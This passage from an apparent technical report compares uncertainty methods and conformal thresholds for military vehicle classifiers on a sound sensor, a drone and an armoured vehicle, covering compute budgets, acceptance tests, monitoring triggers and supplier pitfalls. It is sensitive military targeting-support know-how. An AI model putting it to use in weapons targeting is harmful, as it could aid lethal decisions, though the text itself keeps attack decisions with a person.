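| Conformal threshold | None extra | One number per class | No | 19 examples per class for 95% | Coverage in each class | Shift or an adapting enemy |
| Conformal risk control | None extra | A few numbers | No | Independent flights or drives | Average loss on a new flight or drive | Shift or an adapting enemy |
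| Adaptive threshold | None extra | A log | No | True labels after each encounter | Long-run coverage | Missing or biased labels |
| Noisy pass, raised threshold | 1 | None | Usually | 62 examples for 95% at half the noise level | Coverage within a perturbation radius | Larger changes, or fixed noise |

Conformal thresholds work with any of the scores, so the remaining choice is the score. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles high for both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rate dropout medium for both, and last-layer Laplace medium for calibration but low for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ratings draw on studies with different networks and data, so they are better for deciding what to test first than for making the final choice.

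### A microcontroller that listens for engines

Suppose a battery-powered sensor classifies one sound clip per second as a tracked vehicle, a lorry, a car or no vehicle. Its chip has 256 KB of program storage and draws 25 mW. A camera would be a poor fit for this class of device, because the fastest object detector in *EdgeAI Drone for Autonomous Construction Site Demonstrator* (2025) ran at only 0.85 frames per second on a 216 MHz microcontroller.

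In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested a chip with these limits. The table assumes that the sound classifier is as large and slow as their network for small photographs. The energy figures are time multiplied by 25 mW.

| Option | Program size | Time | Energy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 188 KB | 291 ms | 7.3 mJ | Fallback |
| Two networks | 1.9 KB too large | – | – | Rejected |
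| Three dropout passes | About 188 KB | 874 ms | 21.8 mJ | Rejected |
| One network with extra output heads | 201 KB | 298 ms | 7.5 mJ | Chosen |

The extra heads are small output blocks at the end of one network. Training repeatedly copies weights into each head from a temporary exit at a different depth, which helps make the heads differ. The developer then deletes the temporary exits, and the device averages the heads' scores. On the photographs, the extra heads raised accuracy from 83% to 85% and the share of correctly ranked pairs of right and wrong answers from 84% to 86%. These gains are small, but the heads add only 7 ms. If the developer may not retrain, the plain network is the one to use.

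Trimming 1.9 KB might make two networks fit, but with no room left for other software. *TCUQ* fits easily, but its threshold controls how often the sensor abstains, not how often it is wrong.

With recordings of 50 separate encounters per class, the developer sets each class's threshold at the 46th smallest score. This gives an average coverage of 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The four thresholds take 16 bytes. The sensor wakes a camera whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label.

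### The ten-watt drone

The drone's developer can retrain the classifier, has 500 calibration images (about 83 per class), and expects some labels from the field. The main candidates are three networks or one network with a last-layer Laplace correction, each followed by the same kind of conformal threshold.

| | Three networks | Laplace, 20 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 ms | 7.1 ms | 20 ms |
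| Time at a 10% lower clock speed | 20 ms | 7.9 ms | 20 ms |
| Energy | 180 mJ | 71 mJ | 200 mJ |
| Memory | 36 MB | 13 MB | 40 MB |

The ensemble probably has the better scores. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes last-layer Laplace as competitive with ensembles on calibration, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that, on a robot-control model, the uncertainty from two separately trained networks tracked the robot's success rate much better than that from last-layer Laplace. That test used a cruder, diagonal form of the Laplace correction, and the task was not classification.

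At equal coverage, better scores would help only by making the prediction sets smaller. The ensemble uses the entire 20 ms when the module is hot, so any further delay makes it late. On these figures, the choice is last-layer Laplace with a conformal threshold. The developer should also try the threshold on plain softmax scores and drop the Laplace correction if it doesn't make the sets smaller, unless sensor fusion needs the corrected probabilities.

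The ensemble would become the better choice if three passes took 12 ms on the hot drone and gave usefully smaller sets. Conversion to 8-bit numbers may make the passes faster, but the gain depends on how the developer builds the software. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026), the same 8-bit detector took 3.91 ms in one build and 2.67 ms in another.

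Battery life matters less in this choice than it appears from the table. At 30 images per second for half an hour, the ensemble would use 2.7 Wh and Laplace 1.1 Wh. But *Computer Vision for Real-Time Monkeypox Diagnosis on Embedded Systems* (2025) measured about 5.2 W on an idle Jetson Orin Nano and 5.4 to 6.0 W on one running a classifier. If the drone's module behaves similarly, most of its power draw will be the same whichever method it runs.

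Several other options fail:

- Twenty dropout passes take 120 ms.
- A variational network also needs several passes and would probably do worse than the ensemble.
- An evidential network is fast enough, but plain softmax may rank errors just as well without retraining.
- A noisy pass fits, but its guarantee doesn't cover nets and paint, the expected threats.

### Setting thresholds that can pass the test

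The acceptance test allows 12 misses in 200 encounters for each class. Whether a drone passes depends on chance variation in both the calibration images and the test encounters. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that the variation from the test set becomes negligible only with about a million test examples. The table includes both kinds of variation for 83 calibration images per class, assuming independent examples and no ties.

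| Threshold in each class | Average coverage | Chance of passing in one class | Chance of passing in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th smallest score | 95.2% | 74% | 17% |
| 82nd | 97.6% | 95% | 74% |
| 83rd, the highest | 98.8% | 99% | 94% |

A developer who aims for 95% coverage will therefore probably fail a test of 90% coverage. The drone should use the highest calibration score in each class, as long as the sets still average no more than two labels. If the sets are larger, more calibration images would help a little. With 200 per class, the 197th-lowest score gives the same 94% chance of passing with average coverage of 98.0%.

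### The written claim

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires a monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and support for returning to earlier versions or safer modes. The drone's claim could cover these points as follows:

> In each of the six classes, the prediction set contains the true label for at least 90% of vehicles, and the sets contain at most two labels on average. This claim applies in summer daylight at ranges of 300 to 1,500 metres, with the tested software and power mode. It excludes decoys, vehicles outside the six classes, and nets or paint absent from the calibration images. For the acceptance test, testers run the final software on the drone's own module, using one random frame from each of 200 independent encounters per class. The drone passes if no class has more than 12 misses, the sets meet the size limit, and all of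 299 independent timed runs on a hot module finish within 20 ms. To monitor the claim, the unit selects one encounter in 20 at random and establishes the vehicle's true class, while a computer at the base checks the entropy of one stored frame per encounter for signs of a shift. The claim lapses if 11 sets in a batch of 60 audited encounters omit the true label, if the entropy alarm goes off, if an ambulance gets the single label "military truck", or if the unit confirms a new kind of camouflage. The drone then reports no labels, and an analyst identifies the vehicles.

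A batch of 60 has a 3.4% chance of at least 11 misses if coverage is exactly 90%, and an almost 99% chance if coverage has fallen to 70%. But a full batch takes about 1,200 encounters to collect, so the claim also needs the faster triggers.

### With 60 calibration images or no field labels

Sixty images across six classes leave ten per class. Even with the highest score as the threshold, average coverage in a class is only 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. The chance of passing the test in all six classes is about 1%, so the developer has to give up the per-class claim.

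A claim about all vehicles together is still possible. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a stricter threshold for calibration sets of about this size. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) distinguishes estimating a fixed error rate, as a tester does, from building prediction sets that reach a coverage target with a stated confidence, as a developer does. If the developer uses the 59th smallest of 60 calibration scores as the threshold, coverage is at least 90% in 98.6% of calibrations.

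This claim holds only for the mix of vehicles in the calibration images and guarantees nothing for ambulances. The drone should therefore add "ambulance" to every set and leave decisions about attacks to a person. Last-layer Laplace is still the choice because 60 images are too few to show that an ensemble's sets are smaller.

If no field labels arrive, the original 500 images still support the initial claim, but the unit can't audit it, and the entropy monitor can't detect every change. The claim should then expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, or earlier if the season changes. To renew it, testers repeat the acceptance test with current vehicles and camouflage. The threshold stays fixed between tests.

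### A vehicle-mounted computer

Suppose an armoured vehicle's computer draws 150 W and has 8 GB of memory and 100 ms to process each camera frame. One pass of its object detector takes 15 ms and uses 100 MB. Five detectors take 75 ms and use 500 MB and 11.3 J. A sixth, trained on noisy images, brings the total to 90 ms, 600 MB and 13.5 J.

The developer should choose an ensemble of five detectors with risk control for its boxes, and use the sixth detector as a robust mode that marks additional possible vehicles. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025) found that ensembles took ten times as long as evidential networks on a physics task but were usually at least as accurate. The ensemble is fast enough for use on the vehicle, but the developer should still compare it with a single detector.

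Each calibration example is a whole drive. The table shows the average loss that the detectors may have in calibration.

| Loss | Limit on a new drive | With 50 drives | With 100 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed | 2% | 0.04% | 1.02% |
| Vehicles not fully inside their box | 5% | 3.1% | 4.05% |
| Vehicles whose label is missing from the set | 5% | 3.1% | 4.05% |
| Vehicles missed by the robust mode under attack | 10% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

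With only 50 drives, detection would have to be almost perfect, so the developer should collect at least 100. For the robust mode, a radius of 0.06 and a noise level of 0.25 tighten the 10% limit to 6.4%, before the correction for the number of drives. The crew should expect extra markings in this mode, because in a test by Zargarbashi and colleagues with the same radius and noise level, software that marked possible cars in street scenes covered about twice the area of the cars.

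Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's BinCP would need about 150 passes, or 2.25 seconds per frame, so it suits only stored images. A learned conformal layer is more practical. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), such a layer cut the width of box intervals from 102 to 51 pixels at 90% coverage and added about 3.5 ms per frame on an Intel mini-computer. But the developer can't use the layer until more than 100 drives are available, because training it requires separate drives.

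### Common mistakes in a supplier's evidence

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Timing the wrong setup | No power mode, or times from a desktop processor |
| Ignoring idle power | An energy figure that excludes the idle draw |
| Assuming that 8-bit conversion saves energy | File size reported, but no energy measurement after conversion |
| Treating an abstention rate as an error rate | A "calibrated" threshold set without labelled images |
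| Relying on average calibration error | One number, with no breakdown by confidence level |
| Counting frames as independent examples | Thousands of images, but no number of encounters |
| Applying average coverage to every class | A single coverage figure |
| Ignoring set size | High coverage, but no average number of labels |
| Testing only familiar conditions | Calibration and test images from a random split of one collection |
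| Confusing pixel attacks with camouflage | A perturbation radius, but no trial with nets or paint |

Power mode can greatly change latency and energy use. *Pagoda* (2025) reports that a Jetson AGX Orin took 1.9 seconds to process a batch of text at 62.2 W and 16.7 seconds at 15.6 W, so the low-power mode used more energy per batch, 260 J instead of 119 J. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) sets a good example by calculating energy both with and without the idle draw.

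A lower-precision number format does not always save power. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), an 8-bit classifier on the older Jetson Nano used nearly twice as much power per image as a 16-bit one, because the device ran most of the 8-bit classifier's layers in 32-bit format.

Average calibration error can be low even when a network's less confident answers are poorly calibrated. Ghanathe and Wilton point out that networks give most answers with high confidence, so those answers dominate the average. The average also doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident.

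Testing on a random split can hide the most serious failure, which is a loss of coverage in a new location. Zou and Liu (2024) found in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* that ordinary split conformal prediction lost its marginal coverage when the test data came from a domain absent from calibration. A buyer should therefore ask for test results from a location that supplied no training or calibration images.
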